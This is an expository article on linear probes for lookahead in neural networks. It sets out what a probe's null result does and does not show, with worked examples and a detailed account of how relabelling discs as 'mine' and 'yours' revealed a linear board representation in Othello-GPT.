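# Null results from linear probes for lookahead and future-state representations

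## What a probe is and what it means for one to fail

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a variable from the internal activity of a neural network, which is left unchanged. The variable may be the part of speech of a word, the colour of a disc on a game board, or the move that a chess network would play two turns from now. When a probe predicts its variable well on fresh examples, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the variable. When it predicts badly, the conclusion is much less clear, especially for lookahead, meaning computation in which the consequences of possible future moves or states help to decide the present output. The network might do no lookahead, or it might do it in a way that the probe could not detect.

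The difference matters for AI safety because some arguments that a system is safe rest on the claim that it does no internal planning. Ma and Rui (2026) point out in *Where's the Plan?* that tests of a model's outputs alone would miss planning hidden in its internal states. A probe examines those states, so it is tempting to treat a probe that finds no plan as evidence that there is none.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

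A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the input is a sequence of positions, and every layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every position. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue transcripts of the board game Othello with legal moves. The model has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, and its positions are the moves of the game. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with fifteen layers and activations of 768 numbers, whose positions are the 64 squares of the board. For a given input, a researcher can store any of these activations as a vector, such as the one on square h4 after layer 10.

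Transformer layers add to the activation they receive and do not overwrite it. If h is the activation at some position, then the activation after layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + F(h(l−1)),

where F stands for whatever layer l computes. The running total is the residual stream. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare it to a communication channel, from which each layer reads and into which it writes its result by vector addition. For probing this means that a variable can become readable at one layer, persist through several more, and fade again near the output. Researchers therefore fit a separate probe at each layer, and a failure at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

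### How researchers train a probe

The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs it on many inputs, stores the activations at the chosen layer and position, and labels each one with the correct value of the variable. The probe is trained only on these pairs of activation and label, and has no access to the input or the rest of the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), who gave the tool its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places without disturbing what they measure.

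A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activation before it chooses a class. It computes softmax(Wx), where x is the activation and W is a table of weights with one row per class (three for an Othello square: black, white and empty). Each row gives one weighted sum, the score of its class. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. (Alain and Bengio also add a constant to each score, softmax(Wx + b).) Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Alain and Bengio note that this fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. If a linear probe does badly on its own training data, it is almost never because the optimiser missed better weights.

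The simplest non-linear probe adds one hidden layer and computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Li and colleagues used both linear probes and probes with one hidden layer on Othello-GPT. Many researchers still prefer linear probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a linear probe is simple enough to read what an activation encodes without learning the task itself. One way to check whether a probe has learned the task is selectivity, which compares its accuracy with the same probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels.

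Probes are judged by their scores on examples held out from training. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with many input features can overfit its training data, which makes its measurements meaningless. Holding out random examples is not always enough, because some examples are near-copies of each other. The study of chain-of-thought states (the internal states of a language model while it writes out its reasoning) split the data by question, so that no probe was tested on activations from a chain of reasoning it had trained on. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their probes on 3,000 games of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and tested them on 1,000 games from a separate set of levels.

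### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, which take the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often over many inputs. The network steers a small robot, and the label is whether the robot will turn left or right two steps later.

In the first version of the example, the robot turns left whenever a is 1. On a graph, the "left" points lie to the right of the vertical axis and the "right" points to the left of it, so the axis separates them, and a linear probe finds this boundary easily. A probe with weights (1, 0) for "left" and (−1, 0) for "right" classifies every point correctly. For the activation (1, −1), the scores are 1 and −1, and the softmax assigns "left" a probability of about 0.88. Doubling all the weights raises that to 0.98.

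Now let the robot turn left whenever a and b have the same sign. The "left" points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are opposite corners of a square, and the "right" points are the other two corners. No straight line separates the "left" points from the "right" points. A linear probe computes a score ua + vb + c, which must be positive for "left" and negative for "right". The two "left" points require u + v + c > 0 and −u − v + c > 0, and adding these gives 2c > 0. The two "right" points require u − v + c < 0 and −u + v + c < 0, and adding these gives 2c < 0. No number c satisfies both. A line that cuts off a single corner would classify three of the four points correctly, but the optimum of the standard training objective on these data has every weight at zero, so the probe assigns probability one half to every point.

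A probe with one hidden layer of four units solves the second version. Two of the units compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b), which sum to |a + b|. The other two do the same for a − b. The probe uses |a + b| as the score for "left" and |a − b| as the score for "right". The point (−1, −1) then scores 2 for "left" and 0 for "right", while (1, −1) scores 0 for "left" and 2 for "right".

In both versions, a and b determine the label, so the activation carries one full bit of information about the turn. The linear probe is perfect in the first version and useless in the second because it measures how easily a linear classifier can read a variable from the activation. Alain and Bengio make the same point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw computer code for a picture of it. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn someone in the savannah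 in time to escape. They also observe that a layer can never add information about the input that earlier layers lacked. Yet when they fitted linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

### Baselines and null results

A raw score means little until there is something to compare it with. A baseline is the score that a researcher can reach without the trained network's activations, and a null result is a probe's failure to predict its variable better than a stated baseline. "Stated" matters here, since the same score can be a triumph over one baseline and a null against another. In Othello, a guesser that always answers "empty" is wrong about 53% of the squares. Li and colleagues also fitted linear probes to a copy of Othello-GPT with random, untrained weights, and those had error rates of only 27% to 29%. A probe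 on the trained network with an error of 26% would look excellent beside the first figure. Beside the second it would look like nothing. (Their real linear probes did somewhat better than that and still disappointed them, a result that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later reversed by relabelling the discs.)

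Always guessing "empty" is an example of the simplest common baseline, which predicts the most frequent class every time. More detailed baselines are harder to beat. Nanda and colleagues guessed the most common state of each square at each point in the game, based on 60,000 games, and were right 61.8% of the time without using a network. For text, Ma and Rui used the overall frequencies of tokens (words or pieces of words) as their baseline. Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is very common. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an action was valid. Few were, so it reported the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. A probe that always answers "invalid" gets an F1 of zero, however high its accuracy.

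Another baseline is a probe on the raw input, which checks whether a probe could compute the variable from the input without the network's help. Bush and colleagues gave their comparison probes the Sokoban board exactly as the playing network received it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) did the same for networks that drive a simulated car. Its probes for the car's own path up to 40 steps ahead clearly beat the raw-input probes, although their accuracy declined the further ahead they predicted. If the two kinds of probe had tied, the null would have meant that the network's layers made the car's future no easier to read than it was from the input.

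The randomly initialised network guards against a subtler illusion. Untrained layers scramble the input, and the scrambling alone can help a linear classifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probes on a completely untrained network cut the error from 8% to 2%. The comparison can also come out strongly in favour of the trained network. Jenner and colleagues predicted the best chess move two turns ahead, from activations after layer 12, with 92% accuracy for its destination square, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a random copy of the network. (Theirs was a bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two squares together and so is a little more flexible than a strictly linear one.)

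Ma and Rui trained linear probes on three language models to predict, in ordinary text, the token that the model would produce eight places later. They got a null result: at every layer of all three models, the probes did no better than predictions based on token frequencies. The comparison's statistical power determines how small an effect it could have detected. What to infer from the null is a separate question, which researchers have often answered quickly. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, reports that they commonly take a low score to mean that the property is absent from the activations or at least unusable there.

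### Present states, future outputs and considered futures

Probes in this literature target different kinds of variables, and a failure means something different for each. Li and colleagues probed for the present state of the board, meaning which discs lie on it after the moves so far. This label doesn't depend on future moves, and it is beyond dispute because a short program that implements the rules can compute it from the list of moves.

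A future-state variable is a quantity about the future that a probe learns to predict. In the easier case, it is the network's own future output. The researcher lets the network run, records what it does, and uses the record to label an earlier activation. Ma and Rui had language models finish rhyming couplets and trained probes to predict the closing rhyme from the activation at the end of the first line. Bush and colleagues labelled each square of a Sokoban board by whether, and in which direction, the network would later push a box off it. Labels of this kind are correct by construction because they record what the network did, but a network can reliably do something later without having represented it earlier.

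Labels are hardest to obtain for lookahead in the full sense, where the network considers a future state on its way to a decision. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. An agent that evaluates plans will reject some of them. For example, a chess player might consider a queen sacrifice, see the refutation and castle instead. The sacrifice was part of the lookahead but does not appear in the record of the game. To train a probe for it, an experimenter must guess which line of play the network considered. If the guess is wrong, the probe is trained to predict something the network never computed, and it will fail even if the network looked five moves deep along another line.

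Jenner and colleagues handled this by choosing positions where the guess was fairly safe. They started with 900,000 online chess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best continuation. They removed those that a weaker version of the network could solve, since such puzzles might not need lookahead. They also removed the puzzles that the network got wrong, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the best line in those. They write that if it had looked ahead along another line, this would be hard to demonstrate without knowing which one. The 92% figure is for the remaining puzzles, about 22,500 or one in forty.

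Outside such a selection, the guess is less safe. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same chess network considers several sequences of moves in one position, so there may be no single "correct" future move to use as a label. The move the network finally plays can also be an unreliable label. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors in a chess network can override the result of lookahead, so the network may play a different move from the one its lookahead favoured. If the labels came from the moves played, a probe that correctly decoded the lookahead in that position would be scored as a miss.

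## The argument from a failed probe to an absent plan

Concluding from a null result that a network does no lookahead requires five premises. Let V be the future-state variable the probe targets, such as the move the network will play two turns later.

1. The probe, trained at certain layers and positions, did not beat its baseline for V.
2. If V had been there in a form that the probe can read, the experiment would have detected it.
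3. If the network represented the future at all, it would represent it as V: in the same coordinate frame (the terms of the description, such as left and right or north and south), at the same granularity (the size of the unit, such as one move or a whole plan), at the same horizon (the number of steps ahead), and at the probed location.
4. It would store V in a format that the probe can read.
5. A network that looks ahead must represent future states somewhere.

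Therefore, this network does not look ahead.

The argument is valid. If the network did look ahead, it would represent future states (premise 5), represent them as V at the place the researcher probed (premise 3), and do so in a readable format (premise 4), so the probe would have beaten its baseline (premise 2). The probe did not beat its baseline (premise 1). Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

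Only premise 1 reports a measurement. The other four are assumptions about the experiment or the network, and the argument needs all of them at once. If each had an 85% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 52% of the time. (The conclusion might still be true in the remaining cases, since plenty of networks do no lookahead. The null just wouldn't establish it.)

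### How each premise can fail on its own

In the cases below, a network steers a robot through mazes and does look ahead. V is whether the robot will turn left or right at the junction after next. Each numbered line describes a case in which the premise with that number is false and the other four are true.

1. The probe scored 68% against a baseline of 70%, but the researcher had computed the baseline on other mazes, where most turns go left, and on the probe's own mazes it is 50%.
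2. The researcher trained the probe on only forty mazes, which it memorised, and it did no better than the baseline on new ones.
3. The network stores the coming turn as north, south, east or west, while the researcher's labels were left and right.
4. The network stores "left" as two numbers with the same sign and "right" as two numbers with opposite signs, which no linear probe can separate.
5. The network works backwards from the exit, gives every square its distance from it, and steps to the neighbouring square with the smallest number, without ever representing where the robot will be later.

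Premise 1 can also mislead when it is true, because a probe can tie with its baseline when both succeed. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained a small network to recover two numbers from 256 scrambled functions of them, and compared it with an untrained network of the same design. Once the layers were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly from either network. A researcher who used the untrained network as the baseline would therefore have recorded a null for the numbers that the trained network had learned to compute. Yet at a width of 1,024 units, the two numbers accounted for 99% of the variation in the trained network's activations (when training penalised large weights) and about 20% in the untrained network's.

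Future moves are usually much harder to compute from the input than those two numbers, so a probe and its baseline are less likely to tie at a high score. The chess probes of Jenner and colleagues, for example, did badly on a randomly initialized copy of the network. Still, a report of a null result should give the probe's absolute score as well as its margin over the baseline.

### Five conclusions of increasing strength

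A researcher who doubts some of the premises can still draw a weaker conclusion. The table lists five conclusions from weakest to strongest, the premises each one needs, and further experiments that could make the premise it adds unnecessary, or at least safer to assume.

| Conclusion | Premises needed | Experiments that could support the added premise |
|---|---|---|
| No linear readout of V here | 1 and 2 | More data; a test on a variable known to be present |
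| No readable V here | 1, 2 and 4 | More flexible probes at the same place |
| No V anywhere in the network | 1, 2, 4 and the part of 3 about location | Probes at every layer and position, and on several positions together |
| No representation of the future | 1, 2, 4 and all of 3 | Probes for other descriptions of the future |
| No lookahead | All five | None with probes alone |

The weakest conclusion, that the feature is not linearly represented, can be stated exactly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes that any claim of linear representation should name a model, a location in it, a feature and a set of data. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and constants b keep the average error of Wh + b on those data within a stated tolerance, where h is the activation. The weakest conclusion is therefore that the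 error exceeds the tolerance for every choice of W and b. The argument needs premise 2 to reach this conclusion because the probe searched for W and b using a limited sample. The conclusion does not extend to other layers, models or inputs. It is false if the probe only tied with a baseline that was itself good, because the error is then within the tolerance.

"No readable V here" goes well beyond this, and some information theory shows how far. The mutual information between V and the activation h is

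I(V; h) = H(V) − H(V | h),

which is the uncertainty about V minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. Let L be the probe's expected log loss on fresh examples. No predictor can do better on average than the true probabilities, so L is at least H(V | h), and therefore

I(V; h) ≥ H(V) − L.

A good probe has a small L, which proves that the activation contains information about V. If the probe fails, L is about as large as H(V), and the inequality reduces to I(V; h) ≥ 0, which is true of any two variables. For the robot whose turn depends on whether two numbers share a sign, H(V) and the linear probe's loss are both one bit, so the lower bound is zero even though the activation determines the turn. Since a null result puts no upper bound on the information, the argument needs premise 4 to provide one.

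The word "readable" raises another problem. In a deterministic puzzle such as Sokoban, the starting board already determines every later move of a network that plays without randomness. V is therefore present in the raw input in the information-theoretic sense, so the conclusion only makes sense relative to a limit on how complex the decoder may be. Researchers can test it with more flexible probes, but *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that larger probes need more training data. A null result from a larger probe therefore makes premise 4 safer but premise 2 less safe, unless the researcher also collects more examples.

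A researcher must search the network before claiming that V is nowhere in it. This is the easiest of the added premises to check, but the choice of layer matters a good deal. Lee and colleagues collect studies in which linear readability peaks in the middle layers and then declines. In one 28-layer model, probes for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Probing activations one at a time can still miss a variable that the network spreads over several positions, none of which carries it alone.

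No sweep of this kind can cover every way of describing the future. Ma and Rui's null result covered the layers thoroughly, but only for one token at one distance. The models might have represented the topic of the next clause, or the fact that a list was about to end.

The last step, concluding that the network has no lookahead, depends on a claim about what lookahead is, and the network's behaviour can't settle that claim. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a driver who reaches her children's school from an unfamiliar street. She may have a map, or she may always turn right, which happens to work from there. She may also have an accurate map and never arrive because construction has blocked the roads.

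### What researchers have concluded from nulls

Li and colleagues first drew one of the weaker conclusions in the table. From the poor scores of their linear probes on Othello-GPT, they inferred only that if the model had an internal representation of the board, it did not have a simple linear form. They then tried probes with one hidden layer, which did far better, and in their paper's summary they call the representation nonlinear. This stronger claim depends on premise 3, which Nanda and colleagues later undercut by relabelling the discs.

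Later authors dropped the condition. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) summarises the finding as linear probes having "performed close to random". "Random" must mean the randomly initialised network, on which probes already did much better than guessing. A reader who takes it to mean chance will think the probes did much worse than they did.

Earlier work on language made stronger claims. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) as saying that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues (2017) concluded that if they could not predict a property from a sentence's vector, the vector did not encode it, but added in brackets that it might just not encode it in a useful way. This qualification weakens the claim considerably, since the information could be present but hard for the rest of the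 system to use.

More recent papers tend to give two explanations for a failed probe. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains probes to predict intermediate results, such as how deeply a string of brackets is nested, and takes low accuracy to mean that the information is either missing or not linearly accessible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives nearly the same explanations, that the property is absent or the probe is not expressive enough. Both papers allow for a failure of premise 4, but they leave out a probe with too little data (premise 2) and a variable that the researcher described in the wrong terms (premise 3), which is what happened in the Othello case.

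Some experimental designs work only if a failed probe means the information is absent. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies why models misread charts. It trains linear probes for the coordinates of data points on every layer of the image encoder and of the language model behind it. If the encoder lacks the coordinates, the failure is one of perception, and if it has them, the language model failed to extract them. But the probes would also fail if the encoder held the coordinates in a non-linear format, and the design would then misclassify the failure as one of perception.

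*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) studies how a language model does arithmetic across its layers. It treats a layer as having formed a representation, such as that of a carried digit, when a linear probe reaches 100% accuracy or close to it. Low scores at earlier layers are then taken to mean that the representation has not formed yet, but they could equally mean that it has formed and is not yet linear. The order in which the steps seem to appear might therefore be the order in which they become linearly decodable. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by training linear and non-linear probes side by side and treating a large gap between their scores as a sign of non-linear storage.

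### How much a failure counts for

If a probe's success raises the probability that the network represents V, its failure must lower that probability by an amount that depends on the experiment's power.

The main reason to think a failed linear probe is substantial evidence against a plan is the way networks compute. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activation and then applies a non-linear step such as ReLU, so a linear probe tests roughly what a single neuron could pick out directly. Yuan and Søgaard report that Nanda and colleagues suggested this as the reason world knowledge is often represented linearly, since matrix multiplication can easily give each neuron a different selection of linear features. A network can use a variable stored in a non-linear format, but it must first use some of its limited depth to decode it. Lee and colleagues mention the related idea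 that networks tend to use formats from which they can retrieve information with little computation, though they call it largely speculative.

There is also some evidence that models are more likely to use information that is easy to extract. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that the easier a property was to extract from a model's activations, the more the model's predictions agreed with it. Other studies in the same review found mismatches between what probes could extract and what mattered for the model's behavior, so the correlation is loose.

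A linear null can be useful to someone who wants to monitor or alter a model's plans by linear methods, even when V is present. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of a small non-linear network at a given layer minus the accuracy of a linear readout there. Where the gap is large, the paper predicts that steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the output) will fail even though the information is present.

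Yetman compares a linear probe to a child following the clues in a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow them, an adult can too, but if the child gets stuck, an adult may still succeed. One probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent. If every probe that researchers try fails, however, Yetman counts this as strong though defeasible evidence of absence, and thinks the network then probably relies on something like a look-up table. This is right only if the probes differ in what they assume. Thirty linear probes at thirty layers share one assumption about format and one set of labels, and all thirty can fail if those labels describe the information in terms the network doesn't use.

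It is hard to call a probe's score low without some idea of the best achievable score, and Belinkov recommends setting an upper bound as well as a lower one, for example by training a separate model to predict the property directly from the input. For future-state variables, the upper bound may be far below 100%. When a language model picks its words partly at random, the token eight places later depends partly on chance, and no probe could predict it well even if the model had planned the sentence in detail.

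Premise 4 is also known to fail in some cases. Lee and colleagues cite White and colleagues (2021), whose non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. They also describe a study by Hernandez and colleagues (2024) of facts that language models had learned well. A linear map could take the model's representation of a country to that of its capital, but none did the same for a company and its chief executive. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that such linear maps tend to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training data. So a model can know two kinds of fact equally well but store only one of them linearly. These studies tested facts, not plans. If the pattern carries over, a linear null is the weakest evidence against unusual plans, which safety researchers would most want to find.

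Finally, the researcher must choose the property before training the probe. Belinkov considers this an inherent limit of the method, because it confines the search to properties that someone already thought relevant and for which labels exist. A researcher looking for a plan could probe for many properties, including the next move, the square it leads to, the goal behind it, or a line of play that the network considered and dropped. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) tried to relax this limit by letting a probe discover its own classes, and it found some that annotators do not usually mark. Belinkov describes this as an isolated effort.

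## How the description of the board decided the result in Othello-GPT

Premise 3 in the argument, that the network represents things in the researcher's terms, is easy to assume without noticing. It was false for Othello-GPT. The researchers probed for the present board, not a future one, so there was no doubt that their labels were correct. But the network represented the board in different terms from the labels, and that was enough to produce a null result.

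### The model and the first probes

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs in the centre. On each turn, a player places a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. Those opposing discs then flip to the player's colour. A move that flips nothing is illegal. Discs never leave the board, but they can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move several squares away.

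Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A copy trained without games that open with C4, which make up a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unseen sequences, so memorising games can't explain the low error rate.

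Li et al. trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes did best after the third layer, with an error of 20.4%, slightly better than the 26.7% they reached on a random network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7% after the seventh layer. On the random network the hidden layer barely helped, and the error stayed above 25%. Li et al. called the representation nonlinear because of these scores.

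This null result mattered beyond Othello because it seemed to contradict the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store concepts as directions in activation space that a weighted sum can read. Nanda considered two explanations in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023). Either the network stored the board non-linearly and could use it in that form, or it stored simpler features linearly and the hidden-layer probes computed the board from those. He leaned towards simpler features, but Li and colleagues had changed the network's moves by using those probes to edit its activations, which he counted as moderate evidence for non-linear storage.

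Nanda had heard that Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had recorded a prediction that the hidden-layer probes were computing the board from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was non-linear. The probe scores could not settle the disagreement, because linear probes for black and white would fail and hidden-layer probes would succeed on either view.

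### How Nanda found the other description

Nanda studied single predictions before using probes. He took the first 30 moves of one game and changed the last one, so that a square he calls C0 went from legal to illegal. He then copied the activity of individual neurons from the run where C0 was legal into the run where it was illegal, to see which ones restored the prediction. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of it.

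He looked at the moves on which this neuron was most active, the top 1% from 50 games. Within any one game it fired on every other move, on Black's turns in some games and White's in others. Some of the boards had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, and others had the reverse. A consistent pattern appeared when he reversed the colours on every second board. The neuron fired when C0 was empty, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player to move. These squares are neighbours on a diagonal, so a disc played on C0 would capture the one on D1. The neuron detected one way for C0 to be a legal move, whichever colour was to play.

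At that point he wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". Without checking more neurons, he trained two linear probes, one on the moves where Black was to play and one on the moves where White was. Both were almost perfect. Each also did fairly well on the other's moves once he swapped its answers for black and white, and the two sets of weights were nearly negatives of each other.

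Nanda and colleagues used a single linear probe for all moves by changing the labels from black, white and empty (the colour labels) to mine, yours and empty (the relative labels), where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. They trained on 3.5 million games and tested on 1,000 others. Linear probes with relative labels scored 90.9% at the earliest point probed and 99.6% near the end of the network, while those with colour labels never scored above 75.0%. The network, its activations and the form of the probe were the same in both cases, and the two sets of labels differ only in that two names are swapped on every other move.

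### Why a linear probe cannot read colour

For an occupied square, let C be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let T be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Let R be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

C = R × T.

A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, and the formula gives C = 1 in both cases.

Suppose the network stores R along one direction and T along another, that the two are independent, and that each is equally often 1 and −1. A linear probe for colour has to predict C from a weighted sum of R and T. Since R² and T² always equal 1,

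E[C × R] = E[R² × T] = E[T] = 0, and E[C × T] = E[R × T²] = E[R] = 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. Colour is uncorrelated with both directions, so the best weights are zero. This is the case of the robot that turns left when its two numbers share a sign, with R and T as the two numbers.

If the data include only Black's turns, T is always 1, C equals R, and a linear probe can read colour from the direction for R. On White's turns C equals −R, so the probe needs the opposite weights. The best single set of weights for all turns is therefore close to zero. Nanda's two probes had these opposite weights.

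Adding one hidden layer to the probe removes the obstacle, as it did for the robot. Nanda speculated that Li and colleagues' probes had learned something like this. If so, the probes, rather than the network, may have been computing the board.

### What a score of 75% means

A linear probe for colour can still score 75%, because its score includes empty squares, which are easy to identify. Apart from the four centre squares, which start occupied, a square is empty if and only if nobody has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads, which copy information between positions, pass on which squares have appeared in the move list. Immediately after those heads, a linear probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

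Turning this into a score for the colour probe requires the share of squares that are empty, and Li and colleagues contradict themselves on this. Their main text gives the error rate of always guessing "empty" as 52.95%, while a footnote gives it as 47%. After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty. The network reads at most 59 moves, and the average over those 59 positions is 30 empty squares out of 64, or 46.9%. Always guessing "empty" is therefore wrong about 53% of the time, so the main text is correct, and the footnote evidently gives the accuracy instead of the error rate.

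A probe that detects every empty square and flips a coin for the colour of each disc would score

47% + ½ × 53% = 73.5%.

Nanda and colleagues' colour probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy. If they correctly classified every empty square (47% of all squares), they got the colour right for (75 − 47)/53 = 53% of the discs, barely better than guessing.

A probe can gain even those last three points without knowledge of individual discs. The derivation assumed that "mine" and "yours" are equally common, which is only approximately true. A move that flips f discs improves the mover's lead by 2f + 1, so, averaged over many turns, the player who has just moved leads by about f + ½ discs. If a typical move flips two discs, that is a lead of 2.5 among the 34 discs on an average board. E[R] is then slightly below zero, colour is weakly correlated with T, and a probe that always predicts the colour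 of whoever moved last is right about 54% of the time. Its total score would be about 75.5%. This rough calculation doesn't explain why Li and colleagues' best linear probe did somewhat better, at 79.6%.

Li and colleagues' probes scored 71% to 73% on a random network, which agrees with the arithmetic. The corresponding row in Nanda and colleagues' results shows 34% to 37%. A fitted probe should not do worse than always guessing "empty", so that row may list error rates by mistake.

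The null result from linear probes was correct for colour, because a weighted sum of the network's activations can recover very little information about it. It was a mistake to infer from this that the network had no linear representation of the board.

### Coordinate frames

A coordinate frame is the set of terms used in a description, along with any reference point they depend on. "Left" depends on which way the speaker faces and "mine" depends on whose turn it is, but "north" and "black" depend on neither. Two frames can describe the same facts if the reference point is known. For example, if we know whose turn it is, we can describe the same Othello board using either "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

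Changing the frame makes no difference to a linear probe if the conversion is the same for every input. If a researcher called all black discs "dark", the probe would learn the same weights for the renamed class. The change matters when the conversion depends on a reference variable that varies between inputs. The label C in one frame is then a joint function of the label R in the other frame and the reference variable T, such as C = R × T, and a linear probe can read C only if the network also stores that joint function.

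This suggests splitting the data by the suspected reference variable and training a probe on each part, a quick test that Nanda ran almost by accident. If these probes succeed where a single probe trained on all the data fails, the researcher has probably used the wrong frame of reference. The test requires a guess about which variable to split on, and for Othello that guess came from the neuron.

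The relative frame makes sense in hindsight because Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once the discs are "mine" and "yours". Neuron 1393 can therefore work for both players, whereas in the colour frame the network would need one neuron for Black's turns and another for White's, or would first have to combine colour with whose turn it is. The attention heads also fit this explanation. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, classified the heads of a similar network and found that nearly all the attention in its third layer was of one of these kinds.

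Nanda and colleagues call the original choice of labels a case of "projecting our preconceptions". They also give an example that makes the distinction between frame and format less clear than it is in the five premises. If a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects, one researcher might describe that neuron as a non-linear representation of distance, and another as a linear representation of squared distance, which is what Newton's law uses. Similarly, it is true both that Othello-GPT stores colour non-linearly and that it stores ownership linearly.

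A sceptic of the linear representation hypothesis could fairly object that no failed linear probe will ever count against the hypothesis if researchers can always look for better labels, and that some set of labels will always fit if they have enough freedom in choosing. In this case, however, the evidence for the relative labels goes beyond the probe's success. The labels came from the behaviour of a neuron, they follow from the rules of the game without any fitting to activations, and they correctly predicted the effects of editing the activations.

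### Editing the board

An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to activations during a run, to see whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues picked one square in a position and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the hidden-layer probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, since those layers would otherwise restore the original board. Then they counted the illegal moves that the network predicted and the legal moves that it missed, judged by the edited board. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.22 errors, against 2.23 with no edit. For boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.18 against 1.76, which suggests that the network was using a representation of the board and not just a list of moves.

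They tried the same with their linear probes, and the results were worse than making no edit. Both experiments used the colour labels and so shared the same flaw, which means their agreement was not independent support for a non-linear representation. It must have looked that way at the time, because the experiments were quite different.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with relative labels and a much simpler edit that used no gradient descent. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Over 1,000 cases, this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. They counted errors slightly differently from Li and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable. Such precise control over the moves with so simple an edit would be very unlikely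 if the relative description of the board were wrong.

Linear probes also found a direction for "flipped on this move", with an F1 score of up to 97%. Subtracting this direction for a single disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. In the second half of the game, where the network often computes the legal moves before the full board, adding the board directions still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

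Hazineh and colleagues found limits to this result by editing one layer at a time and comparing the network's output with its output for the intended board. Their edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move, although the probes there were near their most accurate. They also trained much smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head still played legal moves about 95% of the time. Single-layer networks also held a linearly readable board, but editing it did not change their moves in the expected way. A four-layer network behaved much like the full one.

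### Later tests and criticism

Later studies have repeated the comparison between the labels. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network, while *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used the weights Li and colleagues released. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of probe at the best or selected layer.

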